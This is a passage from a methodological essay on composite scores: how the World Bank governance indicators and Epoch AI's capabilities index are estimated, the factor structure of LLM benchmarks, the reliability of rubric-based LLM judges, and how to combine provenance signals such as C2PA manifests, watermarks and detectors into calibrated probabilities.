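Some published totals also don't match the printed category scores. Sweden's category scores give a total of 33.0, but its published total is 36.25. Recalculating every country's total moves Sweden from 13th to 17th and puts Japan ahead of the United States in third place. Rost attributes such gaps to rounding, but rounding category scores to whole numbers can't change their weighted mean by more than half a point. Index makers should check that their published method reproduces their scores before they test alternative designs.

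### Why a stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing

A safety index built from the page counts of six documents from each company would probably pass every test described so far without measuring safety. Companies with large legal departments would probably score high on all six, so changing the weights or the formula would hardly affect the order. According to the OECD handbook, robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible composite. Robustness analysis varies the choices made within a framework, so an error common to every version, such as a badly chosen construct or a biased source, does not widen the intervals.

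Some scoring errors make a ranking more stable when its designers' choices are varied. In Rost's data, all six categories correlate positively, and a single principal component accounts for 71% of their variance. Rost takes this as a sign of a general "readiness factor". A halo effect in the language models' scores would produce the same pattern, and the ranking would then be stable because of a fault in the scoring.

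An unstable ranking also does not prove that the indicators are wrong. Countries with strong policies and a weak civil society are hard to compare with countries that have the reverse, and a wide interval reflects this accurately. In the COIN Tool guide, Saisana and colleagues therefore advise treating robustness as a property of the inference drawn from an index, not of the index itself. On the Future of Life Institute's letter grades, for example, Anthropic scores higher than Mistral under any weights, but whether Meta comes fourth depends on the weights.

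### Rank intervals for the AI company indices

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) and SaferAI all present their headline results as single scores, without rank intervals. An outsider can use the FMTI's yes-or-no scores to test the effect of dropping indicators or weighting the three domains equally. With FLI's letter grades, an outsider can vary the domain weights and the formula for combining domains, but not the weights within each domain.

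SaferAI publishes enough information to run a small version of the handbook's procedure. Only Anthropic or OpenAI can come first, whatever the weights. If every combination of weights is equally likely, Anthropic comes first in 57% of draws with an arithmetic mean but in only 41% with a geometric mean. If the two formulas are also equally likely, Anthropic comes first in 49% of draws.

Drawing weights this freely is a harsh test, but even with SaferAI's own equal weights, switching to a geometric mean puts OpenAI ahead by 33.0 to 32.4. In the random draws, agreeing on a formula would remove only about 2% of the variance in which company comes first, so SaferAI most needs to justify its choice of weights.

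## Estimating a hidden trait from many sources

When several sources measure the same thing, index makers can derive the weights from the data instead of choosing them. They treat each source as a noisy reading of one latent variable (an unobserved quantity, such as the quality of a country's government). They then estimate how noisy each source is and calculate the weights from those estimates.

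The best-known index of this kind is the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover more than 200 economies from 1996 onwards. They have six dimensions: political stability, rule of law, control of corruption, regulatory quality, government effectiveness, and "voice and accountability", which covers citizens' ability to choose their government and hold it to account. The World Bank currently builds the indicators from existing data, combining answers to more than 400 questions from 35 sources, of which 14 are surveys of households or firms and 21 are expert assessments (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*).

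### The unobserved components model

The Bank's staff rescale every question to run from 0 to 1, then average each source's questions on a dimension, so that a source with many questions doesn't count for more. For country $c$, source $k$ and year $t$, the model is

$$y(c,k,t)=\alpha(k)+\beta(k)\,\big[g(c,t)+\varepsilon(c,k,t)\big]$$

where $y$ is the source's score, $g$ is the true level of governance and $\varepsilon$ is the source's error. A generous source has a high $\alpha$, and one that uses only a narrow part of its scale has a small $\beta$. Governance has a standard deviation of 1 across countries. The errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma(k)$, and the model assumes that they are independent between sources.

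The estimate of $g$ is a weighted sum of the rescaled scores $(y-\alpha)/\beta$, if the world average is zero. The weights and the standard deviation of the estimate are

$$w(k)=\frac{1/\sigma^2(k)}{1+\sum_j 1/\sigma^2(j)},\qquad SD=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sum_j 1/\sigma^2(j)}}$$

The published margin of error is 1.64 standard deviations on either side, which gives a 90% interval.

Suppose three sources have error standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 1. Their values of $1/\sigma^2$ are 4, 1 and 1, so their weights are 4/7, 1/7 and 1/7. The weights add up to only 6/7, which pulls every estimate slightly towards the world average. This is sensible when evidence is thin. The margin of error is 1.64/√7 = 0.62, on a scale where most countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5. A fourth source with an error standard deviation of 1 would reduce it to 0.58.

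Nobody can observe the errors, so analysts have to infer their size from how well the sources agree. Under the model, the correlation between sources $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_i^2)(1+\sigma_j^2)}}$$

In the example, the most precise source correlates at 0.63 with each of the others, which correlate at 0.50 with each other. An analyst can calculate $\sigma_1$ from these correlations alone, because $r_{12}r_{13}/r_{23}=1/(1+\sigma_1^2)$. The ratio is 0.80, so $\sigma_1$ is 0.5. A source therefore counts as precise if it agrees with the other sources, whether or not they are right.

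### What the World Bank changed in 2025

The Bank released a revised version in December 2025 and recalculated all scores back to 1996. The original model set the world average to zero every year, so if every country had improved by the same amount, no score would have changed. It also re-estimated each source's parameters every year. The revised model lets the world average change over time and keeps each source's parameters constant.

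The Bank also introduced a score from 0 to 100, where 0 represents a hypothetical country with the lowest possible mark from every globally representative source and 100 represents one with the highest. On this scale, the world average for regulatory quality has risen significantly since 1996, while the averages for rule of law and control of corruption show no clear trend.

The margins of error limit what readers can conclude about individual countries. Jiang and colleagues report that more than 60% of country pairs differed significantly in 2024. Between 2004 and 2024, only about 7% of economies improved significantly on a typical dimension, and about 6% declined. They count a change as significant only if the two years' intervals don't overlap, which is a strict test. Two estimates with equal margins have to differ by 3.28 standard deviations to pass, whereas an ordinary 90% test of the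 difference would require 2.32 if the errors were independent.

The Bank also changed the index's content. It added three household surveys, dropped three sources, and removed 27 political indicators, in some cases because research had not firmly linked them to economic outcomes. The dropped topics included the right to associate and assemble peacefully. Removing the indicators barely affected scores on the two dimensions concerned, and the scores with and without them correlate at 0.99. But selecting indicators for their links to development makes the index weaker evidence that good governance causes development.

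### Six dimensions or one

Critics have long argued that the World Bank never established what its governance indicators measure. In *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?* (2010), M. A. Thomas criticized their vague definitions and the lack of evidence for their construct validity. The Bank still defines governance as "the traditions and institutions by which authority in a country is exercised", which excludes very little.

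Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi, who developed the indicators, replied that construct validity was not a useful test of them, and that Thomas had not shown that they failed it. The first point is unconvincing because someone who reads that a country scores 40 for rule of law needs to know what the 40 refers to, however sophisticated the estimation. On the second point, they were right that a loose definition doesn't prove the scores wrong, but the burden is on the makers of an index to show that it measures the trait it is named after.

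Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack asked in 2010 whether the six Worldwide Governance Indicators measure six things, one or none. Measures have convergent validity if they correlate with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with measures of different constructs. Langbein and Knack concluded that the six indicators lack discriminant validity and that each mostly reflects a general perception of how well a country is governed.

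Jiang and colleagues give the usual defence, that the dimensions are distinct but affect one another. For example, impartial courts can improve regulation, and political stability makes policy easier to carry out. Strong correlations between the dimensions fit both views. If countries reformed one institution and only the relevant score changed, that would be stronger evidence that the dimensions are distinct.

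Some of the correlation also arises because many sources are used for several dimensions. The revision added to this by letting one indicator count towards two dimensions. If two scores each average five unrelated indicators and share one of them, the overlap alone gives them a correlation of 0.2. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the effect, and it is one reason the Bank publishes no overall governance score.

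### Sources that share their errors

Christiane Arndt and Charles Oman argued in *Uses and Abuses of Governance Indicators* (2006) that experts who rate countries may read the same news and one another's reports, so their errors are probably not independent. Averaging removes only the errors that the sources don't share.

Suppose that $K$ sources each have an error standard deviation of 1, and that any two errors correlate at $\rho$. The error of their plain average then has a variance of

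$$\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}$$

This table gives the resulting 90% margins:

| Number of sources | Errors independent | Errors correlated at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±0.82 | ±1.08 |
| 9 | ±0.55 | ±0.95 |
| 16 | ±0.41 | ±0.89 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±0.82 |

With a correlation of 0.25, an unlimited number of sources is no better than four independent ones. An analyst who assumed independence would report a margin of 0.41 for 16 sources, less than half the true margin.

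Shared errors also distort the weights. Suppose three sources are equally accurate, each with an error of 1, but the errors of two of them correlate at 0.6. Those two sources then correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.5 with the third. The model treats the pair's closer agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it estimates their errors at 0.5 and the independent source's at about 1.5. A one-point change in either of the pair therefore moves the estimate 5.5 times as much as a one-point change in the independent source. The model reports a margin of ±0.53, but the true margin is ±1.08. Accounting for the correlation would have given ±0.91 from the same three sources.

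Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi answered that accurate sources also agree with each other, so a high correlation doesn't prove that errors are shared. They compared expert assessments with surveys of firms, whose respondents are less likely to copy the experts, and reported little sign that the experts agreed more with each other than with the firms. The test is sensible, but managers, like experts, may judge a government by how well the economy is doing, in which case the surveys share some of the experts' errors. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024), the last paper on the original method, returns to the problem of correlated errors.

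In the revised version, the Bank excludes expert assessments that explicitly draw on existing sources, as well as Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which is compiled from other organisations' data. Jiang and colleagues concede that experts' judgements may still overlap. They name six organisations whose data receive relatively large weights, of which five supply expert assessments and the sixth combines experts with a household survey. These weights could be large because experts know more or because they share errors, and it is impossible to tell which from the weights.

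The Bank's robustness tests also can't rule out an error that most of the sources share. Leaving out any one source produces scores that correlate at 0.96 or more with the published ones, and equal weights give correlations of at least 0.97 for 2024, but a shared error would remain in both tests. The Bank also reuses a source's last result until a new one appears. Without this practice, the average standard error for 2024 would be 3% to 8% larger, depending on the dimension. Some of that extra precision is doubtful because the model treats a three-year-old result as current.

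### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses a similar method to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability for AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded that paper and some Google DeepMind staff worked on it, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index, which also scores Google DeepMind's models.

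Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\mu_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Educational testers use the same type of formula, known as item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

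The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link the benchmarks. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on X and 27% on Y, which puts its capability 10 points above X's difficulty and 10 points below Y's, so Y is 20 points harder than X. Model B was tested only on Y and scored 50%, so it is 10 points more capable than A. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores, without filling in missing scores.

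Estimating a hidden trait from many sources works well if scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model performed. But developers can choose which results to publish, and a model with only flattering scores will look more capable than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and reduces it by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%.

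No one sets the weights here either. Epoch AI lets each benchmark have its own noise level, $\sigma_b$, which shrinks as scores approach 0 or 100%. From its formulas, the information that one score provides about a model's capability is roughly

$$\frac{\alpha_b^2\,\mu_{m,b}\,(1-\mu_{m,b})}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

Benchmarks whose scores rise steeply with ability and contain little noise therefore count most. Unlike in the World Bank's model, a benchmark's influence also depends on which AI model is being tested. An expected score of 95% provides about a fifth as much information as one of 50%, so an easy benchmark adds little information about the strongest AI models but remains useful for weaker ones.

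### ECI points and current results

Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80. What a given number of points means in practice depends on the benchmark. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes:

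| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The four highest scores among models released up to early August 2026 were very close, according to Epoch AI:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
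| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

Only 1.4 points separate the four models, and each interval spans about six, but the overlap doesn't prove a tie. The intervals describe a model's position relative to the two anchor models, and some of the uncertainty about that distance probably affects all four alike. If so, their order is more certain than the intervals suggest. Epoch AI could resolve this by publishing the probability that one model is ahead of another, which its method can already calculate.

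The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering). Among non-reasoning models, the highest score rose by 6 points a year. A 14-point gain takes a model from 50% to about 95% on ARC-AGI, but only from 50% to 75% on WeirdML.

Measuring the pace of progress requires stronger assumptions than ranking models. Epoch AI treats a 10-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, at least in theory, but this equal spacing depends on assuming that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. Stretching the top of the scale and bending the curves to match would leave every predicted benchmark score unchanged, so benchmark scores can't be used to determine which spacing is right. A model's index score also shifts when Epoch AI refits the index to new data. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1 points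 in the table of leading models and 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a difference well within the margin of error.

The single capability score also hides specialisation. Epoch AI warns that a model can excel in one field and still have a low ECI, and it publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. But the main statistical model has no term for a strength that affects several related benchmarks. An AI model trained heavily on mathematics may beat its expected score on every mathematics benchmark, and the ECI would count these results as independent evidence. Its intervals may then be too narrow, for the same reason as the World Bank's. Training aimed at popular benchmarks has a similar effect. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models do more of it, which would make the gap between open and proprietary models look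 too small.

Even with these flaws, pooling many benchmarks seems to help. Lin and Lin fitted a related model to developer-reported scores, using first ten selected benchmarks and then all eligible ones. In their stricter test, using all eligible benchmarks raised the average rank correlation with held-out benchmarks from 0.80 to 0.84. A simple average of standardised scores reached 0.83 with all the benchmarks, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on the latent-variable model.

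### Model size and the common factor

If one latent variable explains most of the scores, analysts still have to find out what it is. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers have often mistaken a model's size for a capability. Size here means the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training.

Kearns used the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks Sha and Zhao later found to overlap heavily, but studied only one of the six, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The data consisted of 4,395 models' scores on 19 subtasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. A conventional factor model represents the scores as

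$$B=LF+E$$

where $F$ contains each model's capabilities, $L$ shows how strongly each subtask depends on each capability, and $E$ is error. With five capabilities, one of them accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. It was also related to size, which explained 47% of its variation.

Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which lets size influence the capabilities and uses logistic curves. In this version, two large factors account for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third accounts for 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size.

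The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Kearns also fitted a logistic version without size, and its three main factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same figures. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because of the logistic curves, and adding size made little difference. The two logistic versions also divide the usual measures of fit:

| Measure | Without size | With size |
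|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The first three measure how well each version reproduces the pattern of correlations, and they favour leaving size out. AIC and BIC improve when a version makes the observed scores more likely and worsen with each extra parameter. They favour including size, as expected, since larger models tend to score higher.

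Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one subtask at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using the weakest 80% of results on the omitted subtask to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model's advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask on temporal sequences.

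In a simpler and more informative calculation in the thesis, Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, and the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size thus explains some of the agreement between subtasks, but most of it remains. A correlation with size also does not make a capability illusory, because if larger models reason better, a valid measure of reasoning will correlate with size. To show that a factor measures only size, a researcher would have to find that it does not predict performance on new tasks among models of equal size.

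Shared features of the tests may also contribute to the common factor. All 19 subtasks were multiple choice, so a model that handles this format well would score higher on all of them. Kearns uses mathematics benchmarks to illustrate the general problem. If they correlate no more strongly with each other than with history quizzes, researchers have no grounds for inferring a separate mathematical ability. A high correlation among all the tests doesn't support that inference, because it shows that the tests converge but not that they discriminate between abilities.

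### Why precision weights don't suit formative indices

The World Bank and Epoch AI assume reflective measurement, in which the hidden trait causes the scores. In a formative index, the same calculation can give a component almost no weight because it covers something the others miss.

Suppose an AI company index covers safety tests, incident reporting and whistleblowing policy. Across companies, tests and reporting correlate at 0.8, while whistleblowing policy correlates at only 0.2 with each. In a model with one latent variable, whistleblowing policy would count as a very noisy measure of whatever tests and reporting have in common. An improvement of one standard deviation in safety tests would then raise a company's score 19 times as much as the same improvement in whistleblowing policy.

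The World Bank's model can lead to a similar mistake. Jiang and colleagues explain that its error term also includes conceptual gaps, as when a source covers corruption among elected officials but not among civil servants. A source on a neglected form of corruption may give different ratings from the others for that reason, and the model will count the difference as imprecision.

Latent-variable models are easier to justify for combining raters than for combining the parts of a construct. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, for example, all try to judge the same quality when they grade a company's safety framework, so it is reasonable to treat their grades as noisy measurements of it. The institute could estimate how strict and how consistent each reviewer is, and adjust for both. With only nine companies, though, the estimates of consistency would be rough, and a reviewer who disagreed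 with the panel might be the only one who had noticed a problem. The institute would therefore do better to correct for strictness and weight the reviewers equally.

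## Combined scores for single outputs and their provenance

A score for a single answer or essay is often a composite index too, with the same problems of weights, raters and compensation on a smaller scale. Other scores estimate the probability that an AI system made a given text or image. Whether an AI system made it is a question with a right answer, so testers can check these scores in a way they can't check quality scores.

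### How rubric scores work

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular task. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbots' medical advice, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). A language model then decides which criteria each answer meets.

Suppose criterion $i$ carries $p_i$ points, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The answer's score is

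$$s=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

Criteria that describe mistakes carry negative points. A model's overall score is the average of $s$ over all tasks, cut off at 0 and 1.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) used this method for law and finance, with 182 professionals writing 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The writer of each criterion first chose one of six levels and then a number of points within that level. "Critically important" criteria earn 8 to 10 points, "important" ones 4 to 7 and "slightly important" ones 1 to 3, with three matching levels for mistakes. Independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but a valid criterion may still have the wrong number of points, such as nine instead of five.

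An answer that misses a critically important criterion by definition fails to address the question, but under the formula it can still outscore an answer that meets the criterion. Suppose a rubric on appealing a court ruling gives 10 points for the right deadline, 6 for the right court, 4 for mentioning extensions and 2 for advice on paperwork. An answer that omits the deadline but meets every other criterion scores 12/22, or 0.55, while one that gives only the right deadline scores 0.45. Lonkar proved that this kind of masking is possible with any weighted average.

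### How well model judges agree with experts

Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several language models grade answers to 101 tasks. GPT-4.1's kappa with the experts averaged 0.605, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.589, so the model could substitute for an expert about as well as another expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the experts slightly less, at 0.535.

A kappa of 0.6 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the score for one answer. If answers meet half their criteria, two graders with that kappa agree on 80% of verdicts. With 17 criteria of equal value and random disagreements, the difference between their scores for the same answer would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Averaging over 1,100 tasks reduces this to about 0.3 points. A rubric benchmark can therefore compare models fairly precisely even if its score for any single answer is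 rough.

But averaging doesn't remove a consistent difference in strictness between graders. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B as a grader on HealthBench's physician-labelled cases. It matched the physicians slightly better than they matched one another (0.698 against 0.672 on macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally). Yet it scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as grader. Another grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored it 16.3 points higher. Differences in how the two teams ran the model may explain some of the gap, but HealthBench scores from different graders are not comparable.

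Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that HealthBench's physician graders disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences in individual strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so removing the harshest graders would hardly reduce disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Benchmark makers can therefore prevent some disagreements by supplying the missing facts, though most remain unexplained.

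Several teams prefer yes-or-no verdicts because judges agree on them more often, though the evidence doesn't prove that partial credit is worthless. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between models and people (macro-F1) was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts but only about 0.55 with partial credit. Part of this gap comes from the number of verdicts, since random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also found better agreement with two verdicts, but it got them by merging two of its original three, which can only remove disagreements.

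### Criteria that move together

Like the World Bank's sources, the scores one judge gives on a rubric's criteria may share errors. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. After a statistical model removed the effects of each essay's overall quality and each judge's strictness, what remained of the five sub-scores correlated at 0.26 on average, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. If these correlations reflect shared errors, combining the five sub-scores reduces error only as much as combining two and a half independent ones would.

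This resembles the halo effect in human raters, and the models were probably no worse than people. On two sets of English essays, no model's sub-scores were more closely linked than those of whichever of two trained raters showed the stronger halo effect. Asking for each competency in a separate request is a partial remedy. When Sunkavalli did this, the median correlation across six cheaper models fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

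*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested more directly whether criteria affect one another. A model judged each HealthBench criterion alone and then all of an answer's criteria together. With Qwen3-32B, about 11% of verdicts changed, and only 36% of answers kept every verdict. Repeating the same request reproduced at least 98% of verdicts, so random variation can't explain the changes. The 36% is close to the roughly 34% expected if each of nine criteria had an 11% chance of changing. An index maker who adds one criterion to a shared request may therefore change the scores on the others.

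A model's scores for different qualities don't always rise and fall together. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o's scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly followed one common factor, but its scores for safety and conciseness did not. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) found almost no correlation between most of the scores a model gave for different qualities of feedback, while human reviewers' scores were correlated. Low correlations don't prove that a model judged carefully, because random scores would also be uncorrelated.

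### One judge, six metrics

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li et al., 2026) scored 13 models on 800 financial tasks that require looking up data with software tools. The overall score is the average of nine metrics. A program computes three of them: how closely the model's choice of tools matches a reference solution, how few steps it takes, and how rarely it repeats a call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the other six from 1 to 5, including the logic of the steps and the quality of the final answer, so one judge controls 67% of the weight. Its effective weight, calculated from the published results, is about 80%, because the models differ more on the judged metrics.

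Leaving out any one metric swaps at most one pair of neighbours in the ranking of 13 models (Kendall's tau with the published order is at least 0.974). But removing one judged metric still leaves five from the same judge, and they overlap heavily. Across the models, the scores for logical progression and progress per turn correlate at 0.99.

Removing all six judged metrics is a harsher test. The same six models stay on top, but tau falls to 0.69. Llama 3.3 70B rises from 12th to 8th and Gemini 3 Flash falls from 8th to 12th, which shows how much the lower half of the ranking depends on Claude's judgments. The program's ranking isn't better, since a weak model can score well on efficiency by hardly using its tools. Qwen 3.5 9B, for example, got perfect marks on both efficiency metrics but 0.11 for its choice of tools.

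Cao and colleagues also repeated the grading with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only two pairs of adjacent models swapped ranks. They found no sign that judges favour their own family, because DeepSeek's older model did not rise. But this tests only the new judge for bias, and the original judge was a Claude model. Under DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 0.051 to 0.033, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.013 ahead of GPT-5.4 to 0.003 behind. A mild preference for Claude models by the original judge would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the judges.

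In the human check, six annotators graded 90 solutions from three models. Cao and colleagues report that every annotator ranked the models in the same order, but each annotator graded only one model, so a model's high score could reflect a generous pair of annotators rather than better solutions. Three of the competing models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also wrote the reference solutions, which experts then reviewed. If this favours those models, reweighting the metrics won't remove the advantage.

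Cao and colleagues advise readers to use the scores only to compare models under the same judge. A score of 0.75 doesn't mean that a model is right 75% of the time.

### Provenance and its signals

Provenance is where a piece of content came from and how people or software have altered it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes it from truthfulness. For example, a genuine photograph can have a false caption, and an AI-generated diagram can be accurate.

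One provenance signal is signed metadata. C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes a standard under which a camera, editing program or image generator attaches a "manifest" of signed statements about an item's origin, edits and any use of AI. The signature is tied to the content, so software can detect later tampering. But screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip the manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

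A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. One method for text makes a language model slightly favour words from a secret, changing list. A checker then tests whether those words are unusually common. A comparison in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) shows that paraphrasing can destroy this pattern, while some image watermarks survive cropping and compression well.

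A statistical detector looks for typical features of AI output. It works without cooperation from the generator's developer, but *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) warns that text detectors commonly flag human writing as AI-generated.

| Signal | If present | If absent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid C2PA manifest | Strong evidence for what the signer recorded, if the signer is trustworthy | Almost no evidence, since most items never had one or have lost it |
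| Watermark | Strong evidence that a particular generator was involved, if false alarms and forgeries are rare | Weak evidence against AI; another generator may have made the item, or editing may have removed the mark |
| Detector flag | Evidence of AI, whose strength depends on the false-alarm rate | Evidence against AI, whose strength depends on how much the detector misses |

Labelling of AI content is still limited and is most common for images, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026), so a missing watermark is even less informative for text than for images.

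### Microsoft's confidence levels

Microsoft Research's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) evaluated combinations of C2PA manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, which match an item against a database of known content. The researchers modelled 60 combinations, of which 20 gave high confidence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. High confidence requires either a valid manifest that matches the content or a watermark that leads to such a manifest in outside storage. The second route is useful because a manifest is easy to strip, while a watermark holds much less information but is harder to remove.

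The scheme doesn't average the signals, so a possible fingerprint match can't make up for a missing manifest. Microsoft recommends that public tools show only high-confidence results. This avoids presenting a precise-looking number based on weak evidence, but many items will get no verdict. The 20 out of 60 isn't an error rate, because some combinations occur far more often than others. To estimate error rates, testers would have to count how often each combination occurs among AI-generated items and among other items.

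### From signals to a probability

With such counts, anyone can calculate what a combination of signals means. Suppose 20% of the items on a platform are AI-generated. A detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. A watermark check finds a mark in 60% of the AI-generated items and, by mistake, in 0.1% of the others. If the two signals are independent within each group, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{AI}\mid d,w)}{P(\text{not AI}\mid d,w)}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{P(d\mid\text{AI})}{P(d\mid\text{not AI})}\times\frac{P(w\mid\text{AI})}{P(w\mid\text{not AI})}$$

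where $d$ and $w$ are the results of the two checks. When only the detector responds, the odds are 0.25 × (0.90/0.05) × (0.40/0.999) = 1.80, which is a probability of 64%. For 10,000 items, the four possible results are:

| Result | AI-generated items | Other items | Average of the signals | Probability of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,080 | 0.4 | 1 | 99.96% |
| Detector only | 720 | 399.6 | 0.5 | 64% |
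| Watermark only | 120 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Neither | 80 | 7,592.4 | 0 | 1% |

An average gives both "detector only" and "watermark only" a score of 0.5, although about one in three items in the first group is not AI-generated, compared with one in seventeen in the second. Unequal weights would separate the two groups. In this example, a weighted sum with 41% on the detector and 59% on the watermark is exactly proportional to the combined evidence on a logarithmic scale. Unlike the weights in a safety index, these come from error rates that testers can measure. Converting the sum into a probability also requires the share of items that are AI-generated. If that share were only 2%, the probability that an item is AI-generated would be 13% for "detector only" and 56% for "watermark only".

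The 94% also depends heavily on the watermark's very low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 1%, the probability for "watermark only" would fall to 61%, slightly below that for "detector only". Testing a few hundred human-made items would not reliably distinguish between these two false-alarm rates.

Independence is also a strong assumption, because heavy editing may both remove a watermark and fool a detector. Suppose this reduces the share of AI-generated items with the result "watermark only" from 6% to 1%, while each signal keeps its overall hit rate. The probability that an item with that result is AI-generated then drops from 94% to 72%. Testers should therefore measure how often each combination of results occurs instead of multiplying separate error rates.

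### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 94% of the items given a 94% probability of being AI-generated are AI-generated. Testers can check this on items whose origin they know. They can also calculate the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for AI-generated, 0 for not). Lower scores are better. In the example, the Brier score is 0.039 for the average of the signals and 0.034 for the calculated probabilities. The difference is small because the two signals agree on 88% of items, and averaging mainly worsens the estimates for the other 12%. The results apply only to content similar to the test items, and a new generator or a new way of editing can make them obsolete.

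A quality score can't be checked against a comparable truth. Sunkavalli used 100 marked essays to adjust the models' scores to match human markers, which reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points out of 1,000, but the target was still the markers' opinion. Even after adjustment, one of the strictest models put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600. The adjustment can also become outdated. When Sunkavalli switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the same essays scored 133 points lower on average.

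Model judges do better on the parts of quality that can be checked. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met verifiable requirements, the models' correlation with the human raters was 88% of the raters' correlation with one another. On linguistic acceptability it was only 58%, although the models agreed with one another as much as the raters did. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that when judges had an exam's rubric and official answers, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less.

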